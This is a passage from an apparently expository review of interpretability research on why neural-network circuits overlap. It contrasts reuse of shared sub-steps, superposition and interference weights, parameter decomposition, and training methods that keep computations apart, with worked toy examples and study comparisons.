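The team's best evidence comes from an intervention. GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the colour prompts correctly, although it always names one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so rule none of them out. When the researchers forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Some improvement is unsurprising because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong, and the negative mover lowers the wrong answers directly. Forcing the inhibition heads alone, which raised accuracy to 81.5%, is more informative because they act mainly through the mover heads.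 With both interventions in place, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the gift circuit.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose three tasks that obviously share a common core: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. They found each task's circuit in GPT-2 small by removing heads and MLP blocks while the circuit kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Four heads were important in all three circuits, and removing any one of them from a circuit lowered performance by 28% to 79%. One of these heads links neighbouring members of a series, but only when they are in the right order. Another promotes the next member, although most of this promotion seems to come from the MLP block in layer 9.

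The team found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B. Ablating the heads of any one of the three circuits made the model fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% for random sets of heads. This suggests that arithmetic and counting rely on common parts. The evidence would be more convincing with a test on prompts unrelated to numbers or sequences, because the same heads might matter for almost any text.

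Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits by their edges instead of their nodes. They asked CodeLlama-13B to evaluate Boolean expressions, either after an instruction or after a few worked examples, and found a circuit for each kind of prompt. Each circuit contained about 0.04% of the model's edges, or roughly 1,500. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, compared with about 0.04% expected by chance. Each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt, and the shared edges alone did the task significantly better than chance. However, this is one task in two formats, so the overlap provides little evidence about reuse across tasks. Without a noise ceiling, it is also hard to tell how different the two mechanisms are.

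In the string-editing network of Mondorf and colleagues, each circuit contains between 13% and 39% of the neurons. If those neurons were scattered at random, two circuits would have an IoU of at most 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string overlap more than that, which fits the reuse view, but many of the other pairs may not exceed 0.24.

Mondorf's team also merged circuits. One test was "echo", a task that copies a string and then adds its last symbol again. Neither the circuit for repeating a string twice nor the one for reversing it can perform echo, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. This may be because echo's output is the first half of the repeated string followed by the first symbol of the reversed string. Other unions did worse. Merging the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on shifting, and accuracy on reversing fell from 96% to 45%. Since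 a union is larger than either of its parts, a good control would be to add as many random neurons to one circuit as merging adds.

### Edges and baselines since 2025

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the circuits for detecting a wrong sum and a wrong final answer overlap heavily in all four small language models they studied, with an IoM of at least 0.75. They also found that both circuits rely on "consistency heads", which attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits match. Either mistake makes the sum and the final answer differ, so the same heads can detect both.

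This explanation predicts that a model will often miss a mistake when the same wrong number appears in both places. When researchers tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B on such problems ("5 + 8 = 16", then 16 apples), its accuracy fell from about 60% to 12%. Accuracy rose sharply when they replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from a prompt with a detectable mistake.

A map of the circuits showed that those for adding lie mostly in higher layers than those for checking a sum, which suggests that the models do not check by adding the numbers again. Their performance on addition would not suggest this. All four models always added correctly, but the checking took place in the middle layers, before the result was fully available. When the researchers added the signal from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1, accuracy on problems with the same wrong number in both places rose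 by around 81 points.

Feldhus and colleagues describe a "trunk" of edges common to different grading tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for different tasks overlapped far more than random edges would, and circuits from two halves of the same task's data overlapped at least as much. The team cites the split-half overlap as evidence that noise did not produce the trunk. But noise in the search makes circuits look more different, so it is unlikely to create a common trunk and could even hide one. Treated as a limit on how much overlap the method could detect, the split-half figure suggests that some pairs of grading tasks overlap about that much.

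In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied how models recall facts by comparing 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each for a different case from a benchmark of factual questions. Each circuit had 3,000 edges, and the team computed the Jaccard index of the components for all 19,900 pairs of circuits. The circuits overlapped far more than random sets with the same number of components. The team suggests that researchers could store typical circuits and use them as a starting point for new facts, which would avoid much of the computation needed to search for each circuit.

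The random sets match the real circuits in size but not in layer or component type. In a sample of 100 two-step questions, the important components were concentrated in the MLP blocks of the early layers, a second group of MLP blocks around layers 17 to 22, and the last few layers. Circuits for something other than facts, such as verb agreement, would be a better comparison.

Zhao's team also found some evidence against simple reuse. To answer a two-step question (the language associated with the developer of the game *Crysis 2*), the model used middle and late components that it did not use for the corresponding one-step question. The model therefore does more than run the one-step circuit twice, at least in this example.

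The table compares the overlap results. The chance levels for the studies by Merullo, Bhaskar, Mondorf and Bertolazzi follow from the circuit sizes.

| Study | Model | Unit | Circuit size | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | Heads | 28 and 29 | IoU 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Lan and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Heads and MLP blocks | Enough for 80% of performance | Four important heads common to three tasks | None for overlap |
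| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Edges | About 1,500 | IoM 0.63 | 0.0004 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 58-million-parameter transformer | Neurons | 13–39% of the network | IoU mostly 0.20–0.30, up to 0.42 | 0.07–0.24 |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters | Edges | About 20 to 320 | IoM 0.75–0.92 | Below 0.001 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Edges | 200 | IoU 0.16–0.42 | Below 0.06 |
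| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Components | 3,000 edges | Far above baseline | Random sets of equal size |

### From the same parts to the same algorithm

Li and Subramani found considerable overlap even between unrelated tasks, so overlap above a random baseline is weak evidence that two tasks share a sub-step. Several other things could produce that overlap.

Two tasks may share only the form of their answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts also influence a model's answers to prompts in ordinary language. The paper notes that both kinds of prompt ask for a yes or a no, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or might only turn the result into one of those words. The same doubt applies to Bertolazzi's error circuits, which both output "valid" or "invalid", although the consistency heads show that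 these circuits share more than their answers. Feldhus's team addressed the problem by comparing the circuit for rating texts from 1 to 5 with the circuit for giving the same texts verbal labels, so whatever the two circuits share is unlikely to be the final choice of words.

The wording of the prompts could also cause the overlap. Lan's team used the same sentence templates for all three series in GPT-2 small, so some of the common heads may handle the template. They used bare sequences in Llama-2-7B, which makes this less likely there. Bertolazzi's team kept only edges that recurred across several of their eight templates, which removes edges that depend on one phrasing but not edges that every arithmetic problem with this layout would need. Merullo's two tasks are worded too differently for a common template to explain their overlap.

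Some parts may be so general that they serve nearly every task. Feldhus's group tested this by ablating the trunk and asking factual questions. In four of their five models, this did less harm than ablating random components in almost every test, so the trunk does not seem necessary for every task. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after a random ablation. Ablating only the trunk's three attention heads reduced accuracy to 63%, whereas ablating three random heads had no effect. Circuits for recalling facts also contained most of this model's trunk. Its trunk may therefore retrieve or check facts as well as judge quality.

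Even a part that serves only two tasks might do a different job in each. This could explain why the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting strings overlap so much but do relatively badly on each other's tasks. Alternatively, the neurons they share may do a general job, and the important differences may lie elsewhere.

The most direct test is to move a signal from one task to another. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the trunk's activity while a model gave a text the highest rating, then inserted it while the model processed a prompt whose correct label was negative. If the trunk carries a general judgment, the label should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in at least 99% of cases on four of the five datasets. Across all five models, however, the insertion changed fewer than half of the labels in 16 of the 24 model-dataset combinations tested.

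They attribute these failures to the last layers, which they think turn the same judgment into a label in different ways. As evidence, they found that changing the trunk's activity along a single direction could still move ratings in models where inserting the whole pattern failed. But transfer would also fail if the same components carried different signals for ratings and labels. The size of the trunk may matter too. The version they merged from three tasks has ten components in Qwen2.5-7B but only two in Qwen2.5-14B, so inserting its activity probably replaces much more of the smaller model's computation.

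Merullo's intervention is the clearest evidence for a common algorithm, because the researchers used what they had learned on one task to predict how later heads would respond on the other. Bertolazzi's consistency heads are nearly as strong evidence, since a single mechanism explains why the model succeeds on both kinds of mistake and fails when the two numbers agree. The overlap between Zhao's fact circuits could have several other causes, and Bhaskar's result concerns a single task.

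### Reuse and generalisation

Supporters of the reuse view can argue that reuse is important even if some overlap has more mundane causes, because reuse may be what allows models to generalise. A mover head that copies whichever word earlier heads select will work for names, colours and capitals, and for combinations of sub-steps that never occurred in training. A model with a separate copying mechanism for each task would have to learn each mechanism from that task's examples. Lan's group similarly suggests that models may learn to reuse parts efficiently across tasks with a common abstraction, and sees a possible application in transfer learning, where training on one task improves performance on another.

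None of these studies tests the argument directly, which would require training networks that differ in how much their circuits share and comparing them on new tasks. Two of the failures give it some indirect support. GPT-2 Medium has inhibition heads that could solve the colour task but does not direct them at the wrong colours, and the arithmetic models compute the right sum but don't use it to check an answer. In both cases, performance improved greatly when researchers made the missing connection. These examples suggest that reuse helps when it occurs, but also that a model can have a general part and not use it on a task where it would help.

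High overlap doesn't guarantee transfer either, as the reversing, swapping and shifting circuits show. Overlap also doesn't seem to grow with model size. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo's team listed the ten heads that most directly affected the prediction on each of their two tasks. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists, and the larger GPT-2 XL had none. Larger models usually generalise better, so we would expect more overlap in the larger model if overlap measured the kind of reuse that produces generalisation.

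The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to do the same thing. In GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the gift task (four movers and one negative mover) behaved the same way on the colour task, though they were not among the most important heads for it. The model may therefore still build its skills from general operations. But if several heads can perform the same operation, two tasks can use different heads for it and have no overlap, so a map based on overlap would not show the operation they share.

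## The view that sharing is compression of unrelated computations

According to the compression view, two computations can share weights even if they have no sub-step in common. A network has too few neurons and connections to give each computation its own, so training packs unrelated computations into the same weights, which causes some errors. If this is right, a high overlap between two circuits may not be evidence of how the model organises its skills, and researchers have to separate a computation from the others before they can understand it.

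### Superposition

On this view, each feature in a layer corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activity, and when several features are present, their contributions add up. A layer of 100 neurons can have only 100 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more features than that, so some directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others, an unwanted signal called interference.

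Interference causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, which has two features in a single dimension. Suppose one feature pushes a number above zero and the other pushes it below. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, can recover the first feature from the positive values, and a second ReLU with the sign reversed can recover the other. Both readings are exact unless both features are present, which happens less often as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

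Researchers first suspected superposition because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Such neurons are weak evidence on their own. Shi and colleagues point out that they also appear in networks whose features all lie at right angles, if the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. They therefore define superposition without referring to neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one to a stated accuracy.

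### Three features in two hidden units

A slightly larger case shows what superposition does to connections. A network has three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, and its task is to copy each input to its own output. Each input writes to the hidden units along a unit vector, and the three vectors lie 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The outputs read the hidden units along the same vectors. If W is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, the network computes

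y = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Multiplying out WᵀW gives the virtual weight from every input to every output:

| | To output 1 | To output 2 | To output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From input 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From input 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The task needs only the three connections on the diagonal. The other six exist because three vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. When only the first feature is present, the input (1, 0, 0) gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into the correct output, (1, 0, 0). When the first two are present at full strength, (1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each loses half its strength. If the second is only half as strong as the first, it disappears from the output, because (1, 0.5, 0) gives (0.75, 0, 0). With all three at full strength, every output is zero.

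Measures of edge overlap don't detect this. The circuit for the first feature has two edges, one from its input to the first hidden unit and one from that unit to its output. The other two circuits have four edges each, since they use both hidden units. No edge belongs to more than one circuit, because every edge starts at one feature's input or ends at one feature's output, so the IoU is zero for every pair. Yet all three circuits pass through the first hidden unit, and any two of them disturb each other when they run together. Node overlap detects the shared units but can't measure how much damage they cause.

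Drawing the graph with virtual weights does not help, because each of the three circuits then has only one edge, and the six connections that cause the problem belong to none of them. A search that tests one feature at a time would rate these six as unimportant, because they change nothing when the other features are absent.

Compression can also make related features overlap, and this overlap is sometimes useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks that had to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts, where some words often appear together. It reports that the networks arranged features according to how often they occurred together, so that words present at the same time strengthened each other's signals. For example, if the directions for two words lie 60° apart, each word adds 0.5 to the other's reading. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading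 recovers both words exactly when they appear together. A word on its own then reads as 0.5 and produces no false signal for its partner.

### Weight superposition

The three copying circuits had separate edges because their inputs and outputs were separate. Deeper in a network, features can be in superposition on both sides of a weight matrix. Suppose the same network has to double each feature before reading it out. Two more hidden units could do this with two weights of 2, one from each old unit to a new one. The first weight would be used for all three features and the second for two of them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition, where the weights have to overlap because the features on both sides do. Measuring edge overlap would detect the sharing in this case.

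Weight superposition makes it hard to read a network's circuits directly from its weights. Even if researchers knew every feature, expanding the weights into feature-to-feature connections, or virtual weights, would produce many connections like the six −0.5s. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these interference weights and discuss two definitions. The first counts as interference the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal weight the network would have without the bottleneck. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

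The six −0.5s count as interference under both definitions. Deleting them makes the copying exact for every combination of features. But they can't be deleted from the two-unit network, because they are products of weights needed for the copying, so removing them would require a third hidden unit.

### How many computations fit into one network

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, provided few are present at once, but the number of separate computations grows much more slowly. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel estimated the limit on the number of computations with a construction that packs many small networks into a large one, often called circuits in superposition.

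Suppose there are T small networks with d neurons per layer, and one large network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than T × d, so the small networks can't all have neurons of their own. Each input requires only z of the T small networks, and the others should stay at zero. In the corrected version of the construction, from 2025, every small neuron has S copies among the large network's neurons. The copies are spread out so that the corresponding neurons of any two small networks have at most one large neuron in common. The weight matrix of a layer is then a sum over all the small networks:

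W = Σ E · w · U

For each small network, U recovers the value of each neuron by averaging its copies, w applies the small network's weights, and E copies the result to the neurons of the next layer. A single weight in the large network can contain contributions from several small networks, so circuits for unrelated tasks would share edges.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of small networks that fit is

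T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

A layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of a small one has d². Apart from the factor z², the small networks can therefore have about as many weights in total as the large network. If each small network had its own neurons, only D/d small networks would fit. No construction could give the small networks far more weights in total than the large network has, because the large network has to hold all the information needed to specify what each small network does.

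The first version reached a similar conclusion but contained a mistake about how errors build up over several layers. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones because they share neurons. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights carry the leaked signal onwards, and some of it returns to the active circuits as noise. All T circuits take part, including those the input doesn't need. Unless suppressed, the noise grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the small networks outnumber the available neurons.

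The correction relies on the flat part of the ReLU. If an inactive circuit gives zero for any sufficiently small input, neurons that only inactive circuits use stay at zero and block the noise. Noise can then pass only through the few neurons that active circuits use, and its typical size is about √(zTd²/D²). Each circuit has to use a small fraction of the neurons because any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through.

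A later test used hand-coded weights to combine many small networks into one large network. Each small network rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own random angle, five times in a row, but only if a switch was on. Plain rotations would not have worked, because they preserve small errors instead of removing them. Each small network had four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the switch. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 rotation circuits if none shared neurons, but it contained 557.

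An error of 1 or more meant that a circuit did no better than guessing. The average error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations with one circuit active, and for three rotations with more circuits active. All 557 circuits beat guessing for two rotations when one was active, but for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on its first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been silent, those neurons let in more noise and the errors grew quickly.

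The formula is a poor guide for a network of this size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it would allow up to 62,500 circuits, but the construction worked well only while T(d/D)² stayed below roughly 0.004. At a width of 1,000, that limit allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without superposition. At a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000, ten times as many as would fit without superposition. The advantage may therefore appear only in wide networks. A network designed only for rotations could also do better than this general method.

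These results make it harder to explain how language models memorise so many facts. Recalling each fact may not be an independent computation. The Eiffel Tower's city and France's capital are both Paris, so a model could use the same neurons to recall both. Such reuse would mean that a network contains far fewer separate circuits than its apparent skills suggest.

### What small networks learn

The construction shows what a network could do, but training might find something else. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the Universal-AND problem. The network receives a list of 0s and 1s and has to output, for every pair, whether both are 1. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. Newgas usually gave the network 1,000 hidden neurons, far fewer than one per pair, and set three inputs to 1 at a time.

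An earlier theoretical solution connects each neuron to a random selection of inputs and leaves the other weights at zero. In the trained networks, by contrast, each neuron had a sizeable weight from every input. The weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest.

To see how this yields an AND, take any two inputs and sort the neurons by their weights from those two. In group A both weights are 0.1, and in group C both are −0.25. Group B1 has 0.1 from the first input and −0.25 from the second, and group B2 has the reverse. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and leaving aside all other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

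| Neurons | Both inputs off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Group B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Group C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Without the ReLU it would always be zero, because the positive and negative contributions would cancel. The other inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout averages over hundreds of neurons. Any pair of inputs sorts the neurons into four such groups, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers. The network kept this arrangement even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

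The circuits for two pairs that share no input use the same hidden neurons, so their node IoU among hidden neurons is 1. Their edge IoU is 0, because they have different inputs and different outputs. Two pairs that share one input have an edge IoU of 1/5. None of these figures depends on how much the circuits interfere, which varies with the number of inputs that are on.

Newgas's explanation is that a dense circuit has more noise in each neuron but averages over many more neurons. With s inputs on and d neurons, the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d in the dense solution and to s/(√d · log²m) in the sparse one, where m is the number of inputs. The dense solution therefore has the lower error variance when few inputs are on. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. With 100 inputs, cruder solutions began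 to appear once about ten inputs were on, especially in networks with few neurons.

Newgas's result does not show that trained networks generally learn dense circuits. The theoretical design connects a neuron to each input with probability log²m/√d, which is about two thirds at the size Newgas used (with natural logarithms), so the "sparse" design would hardly be sparse there either. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the readout followed a similar pattern, which suggests that the network computes its outputs largely by reading from a random mixture of inputs. The network also had only one layer of computation, so it had none of the noise that inactive circuits introduce in deeper networks. In preliminary experiments with another one-layer network, circuits became sparsely connected only after the researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper layer.

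Researchers still lack clear examples of trained networks that compute in superposition over several layers. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that one toy model that seemed to be an example probably isn't.

### Interference weights in a trained transformer

Interference weights are easier to look for, because researchers can measure how each connection affects the loss. Olah, Turner and Conerly, of the AI company Anthropic, began with the copying network described above, enlarged to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

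In that network, the useful weights were also larger, so a researcher could have found them by size. The group then replaced copying with a more complicated set of connections, packing 128 features into 16 dimensions, and the useful weights and the rest overlapped in size. They describe the work as informal and preliminary, but a later result supports it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reran a toy model of this kind with a method that learns to rank the virtual weights by importance. Setting the lowest-ranked weights to zero reduced the loss below the complete network's, as expected if those weights did only harm.

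In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but the direct connections from tokens to predictions have to pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. They replaced the MLP block's neurons with 4,096 more specific features and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and predictions. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's number of parameters.

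They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths through the model almost always outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from the same token. If training had adjusted each virtual weight separately, there would have been no reason for this one to become large. The example is convincing partly because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the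 large weight can't result from a poor choice of features.

Throughout the model, a weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful or harmful. Both kinds occurred at every size, although in some cases, such as a feature for Chinese text, the largest weights were also sensible. Effectiveness was a better indicator. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights were still mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range.

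The team then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, compared with a loss of about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Most virtual weights therefore have little effect on the loss, as the compression view predicts.

The view also raises the hope that removing the interference would leave a small, readable set of connections, but here the results are less favourable. After 85% of the virtual weights are removed, about 50 million remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half had positive average helpfulness. The total benefit is more concentrated, with an estimated 2.4% of the weights accounting for 90% of it. That is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model, and removing all the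 others together might do more harm than these separate measurements suggest.

Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units. For instance, a model might have a general rule that tokens that end a word lead to tokens that begin one. This rule would take a huge number of connections if the units were individual tokens, but only one if they were groups of tokens.

### Splitting the weights into parts

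Another way to find better units is to divide the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They look for parts that add up to the original network, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

The method first writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

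Each part reads a single number from the layer's input along the direction v and writes it to the output along the direction u. The sum can contain more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations in superposition. A remainder holds whatever the parts don't reproduce, and training keeps it small.

Next, a second neural network estimates how important each part is at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the part there should not change the model's predictions, and an importance of 1 means that the part has to stay. Training pushes these values down so that as few parts as possible count as important.

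The method then checks the estimates by multiplying each part by a number between its importance and 1, running the model with the altered weights, and comparing the predictions with the original ones. A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, and a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Some combinations of strengths are random, and others are adversarial, meaning that an optimiser searches for the combination that changes the predictions most. Training then adjusts the parts to reduce that change.

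Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a much weaker check. If one part added 5 to a signal and another subtracted 5, removing both would change nothing, and the method could wrongly label both unimportant. It could also create a separate part for every text in the training data and label only that part important for that text, which would reproduce the predictions without revealing anything about the network. Varying the parts in every combination rules this out, because the parts created for other texts would interfere.

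Finally, training penalises parts that are important too often. Without this penalty, the method could leave two unrelated parts merged if they write in the same direction, because their sum is also a rank-one matrix. The penalty favours splitting them into parts that are each needed less often.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts for the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices, and VPD used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important at each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or predicting the rest of an emoticon. Parts of the attention layers usually spanned several heads, including a pair of parts that directs attention to the previous token. A circuit search that treats whole heads as units would split such a computation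 and mix it with others.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the parts at full strength and the remainder left out, the loss was 2.72, and with random weakening it was 2.84. Keeping only the important parts gave a loss of 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had already reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training, so the important parts leave out much of what it learned later.

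After 20 steps of adversarial search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts, the predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, so some of these combinations can wreck the model's output. The team thinks VPD should do better, but they don't expect complete robustness, because an adversary can add up interference from many unused circuits until it overwhelms the signal.

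Methods that replace a layer with a larger set of features tend to split broad features into ever narrower ones as the set grows. VPD did seem to avoid this problem. When the number of available parts varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. This suggests that the number in use reflects something about the model, or at least that it doesn't depend entirely on the method's settings.

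VPD used 9,972 rank-one parts, which is surprisingly few if the compression view is right. Each of the model's 24 matrices has a side of 768, so splitting them all exactly into independent rank-one parts could take up to 18,432. Some matrices may still hold more parts than their dimensions would normally allow, and VPD's penalties favor using few parts. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that this model's weights contain vastly more computations than they have room for. Preliminary decompositions of GPT-2 small suggest the same.

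Treating the parts as nodes in a circuit gives another way to measure overlap. For the prediction of "her" in "The princess lost her crown", the team found a circuit of 150 parts, counting a part separately at each token where it matters. The circuit for "his" in "The prince lost his crown" had 160 parts, and the two circuits shared 95, for an IoU of 0.44. Both circuits contained parts that respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun, but only the first contained the parts that carry the information that a princess is female. Some parts in these circuits matter at almost every token, so they would probably appear in the circuit for any similar sentence.

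VPD separates parts by when the network needs them, so it would have trouble with circuits that are all active at every token or always active together, according to a comment on the post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Some parts are also still mixed, such as one that contributes to "her" but responds to scientific text as well as female names. Turner and colleagues point out that splitting the matrices doesn't remove interference weights either, because the parts still communicate through the crowded residual stream.

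A deeper objection is that shared weights may not be a sum of separate contributions. In the doubling network, each feature alone would need the matrix 2wwᵀ, where w is the feature's direction. Adding these matrices for the three directions gives a matrix that multiplies everything by 3. The network needs one that multiplies by 2, and a single such matrix serves all three features.

One can reply that doubling in this example is one computation that three features share, so there is nothing to separate. Olah, Turner and Conerly accept that this view is tempting when features share a weight completely, but they find it less natural when the sharing is partial. They suggest that a shared weight may sometimes be closer to the largest of the values that the circuits need than to their sum. If one circuit needs a weight of 2 and another needs 3, the shared weight might be 3. A decomposition could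 split this into a part of 2 that both circuits use and a part of 1 that only the second uses, but that would not recover a separate weight for each circuit.

The ReLU adds a further difficulty because a neuron's response to one signal depends on everything else that reaches it, so removing one part can shift the point at which the neuron starts to respond to the others. The results for the 67-million-parameter model don't settle the objection. The loss rises when only the important parts remain, but this could be because the weights don't divide into additive parts or because training hasn't yet found the right parts.

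## The view that networks can be trained to keep computations apart

Researchers who see sharing as reuse or compression mostly study networks after ordinary training. Others want to change the training because they think it causes much of the entanglement. Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to improve the outputs, so it doesn't favour a tidy arrangement of weights over a tangled one that gives the same outputs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes changing the training as a bet that it will be easier to train an untangled network than to untangle an ordinary one.

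This view is compatible with the other two. If sharing is reuse, a network has to learn the common sub-step twice to keep two computations apart. If sharing is compression, the network needs to be wider to separate them.

### Making long connections costly

An early method, brain-inspired modular training, borrows an idea from biology. A long nerve fibre costs a brain energy and space, so neurons that work together tend to sit close together. An artificial neuron has no position, and swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their weights changes nothing. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a place on a plane and added the total length of the wiring to the loss:

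loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d·|w|

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases are penalised too. If neighbouring neurons and neighbouring layers are each one unit apart, and distance is measured along the grid, a weight of 0.5 to the neuron directly above adds 0.5 to the penalty. The same weight to a neuron three places further along adds 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training therefore removes long connections first, unless they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

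Gradient descent alone can leave two neurons that work together stuck at opposite ends of a layer. So about every 200 steps, the method takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its layer if the swap shortens the wiring.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compute two formulas at once, one using only the inputs x₂ and x₄ and the other only x₁ and x₃. The network split into two parallel parts with no visible connection between them. They also tried three formulas with common terms: x₁², x₁² + x₂², and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One layer ended up with three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. The penalty removed connections between unrelated computations but let related ones share neurons, since computing x₁² three times would have taken more wiring.

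Performance fell only slightly on easy tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on adding numbers modulo 59 stayed at 100%. On one of the formulas, the error rose about elevenfold, but only to 0.0013.

The addition network also shows that parts can look separate without working separately. It had three parallel modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The modules seem to supply different pieces of a single computation. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but if each module could do the addition alone, the remaining two should still have given the right answer.

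All of these networks were small, and Liu and colleagues left language models to future work.

### Rewarding separate groups of neurons

Golechha and colleagues make separation a direct training target. They divide the neurons into groups and reward the network for its clusterability C, the share of squared weight that lies inside the groups:

loss = cross-entropy − λC

The study used four groups and set λ to 40, so raising C from its chance level of 0.25 to 1 lowers the loss by 30 for each weight matrix. By comparison, guessing at random among ten image classes gives a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predictions, of only about 2.3. The network therefore has to learn the task with separation as a nearly fixed requirement.

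The researchers had found that ordinarily trained networks were highly enmeshed. In these networks, an algorithm based on which weights change together during training gave a slightly better starting division, but the advantage disappeared once the new loss took effect. They therefore cut each layer into four equal blocks, which is reasonable in a network trained from scratch because its neurons have no roles yet.

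A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every part fully separated. An image classifier kept its accuracy above 95% on every class. But when Gemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the version with separate groups did worse than the ordinary one.

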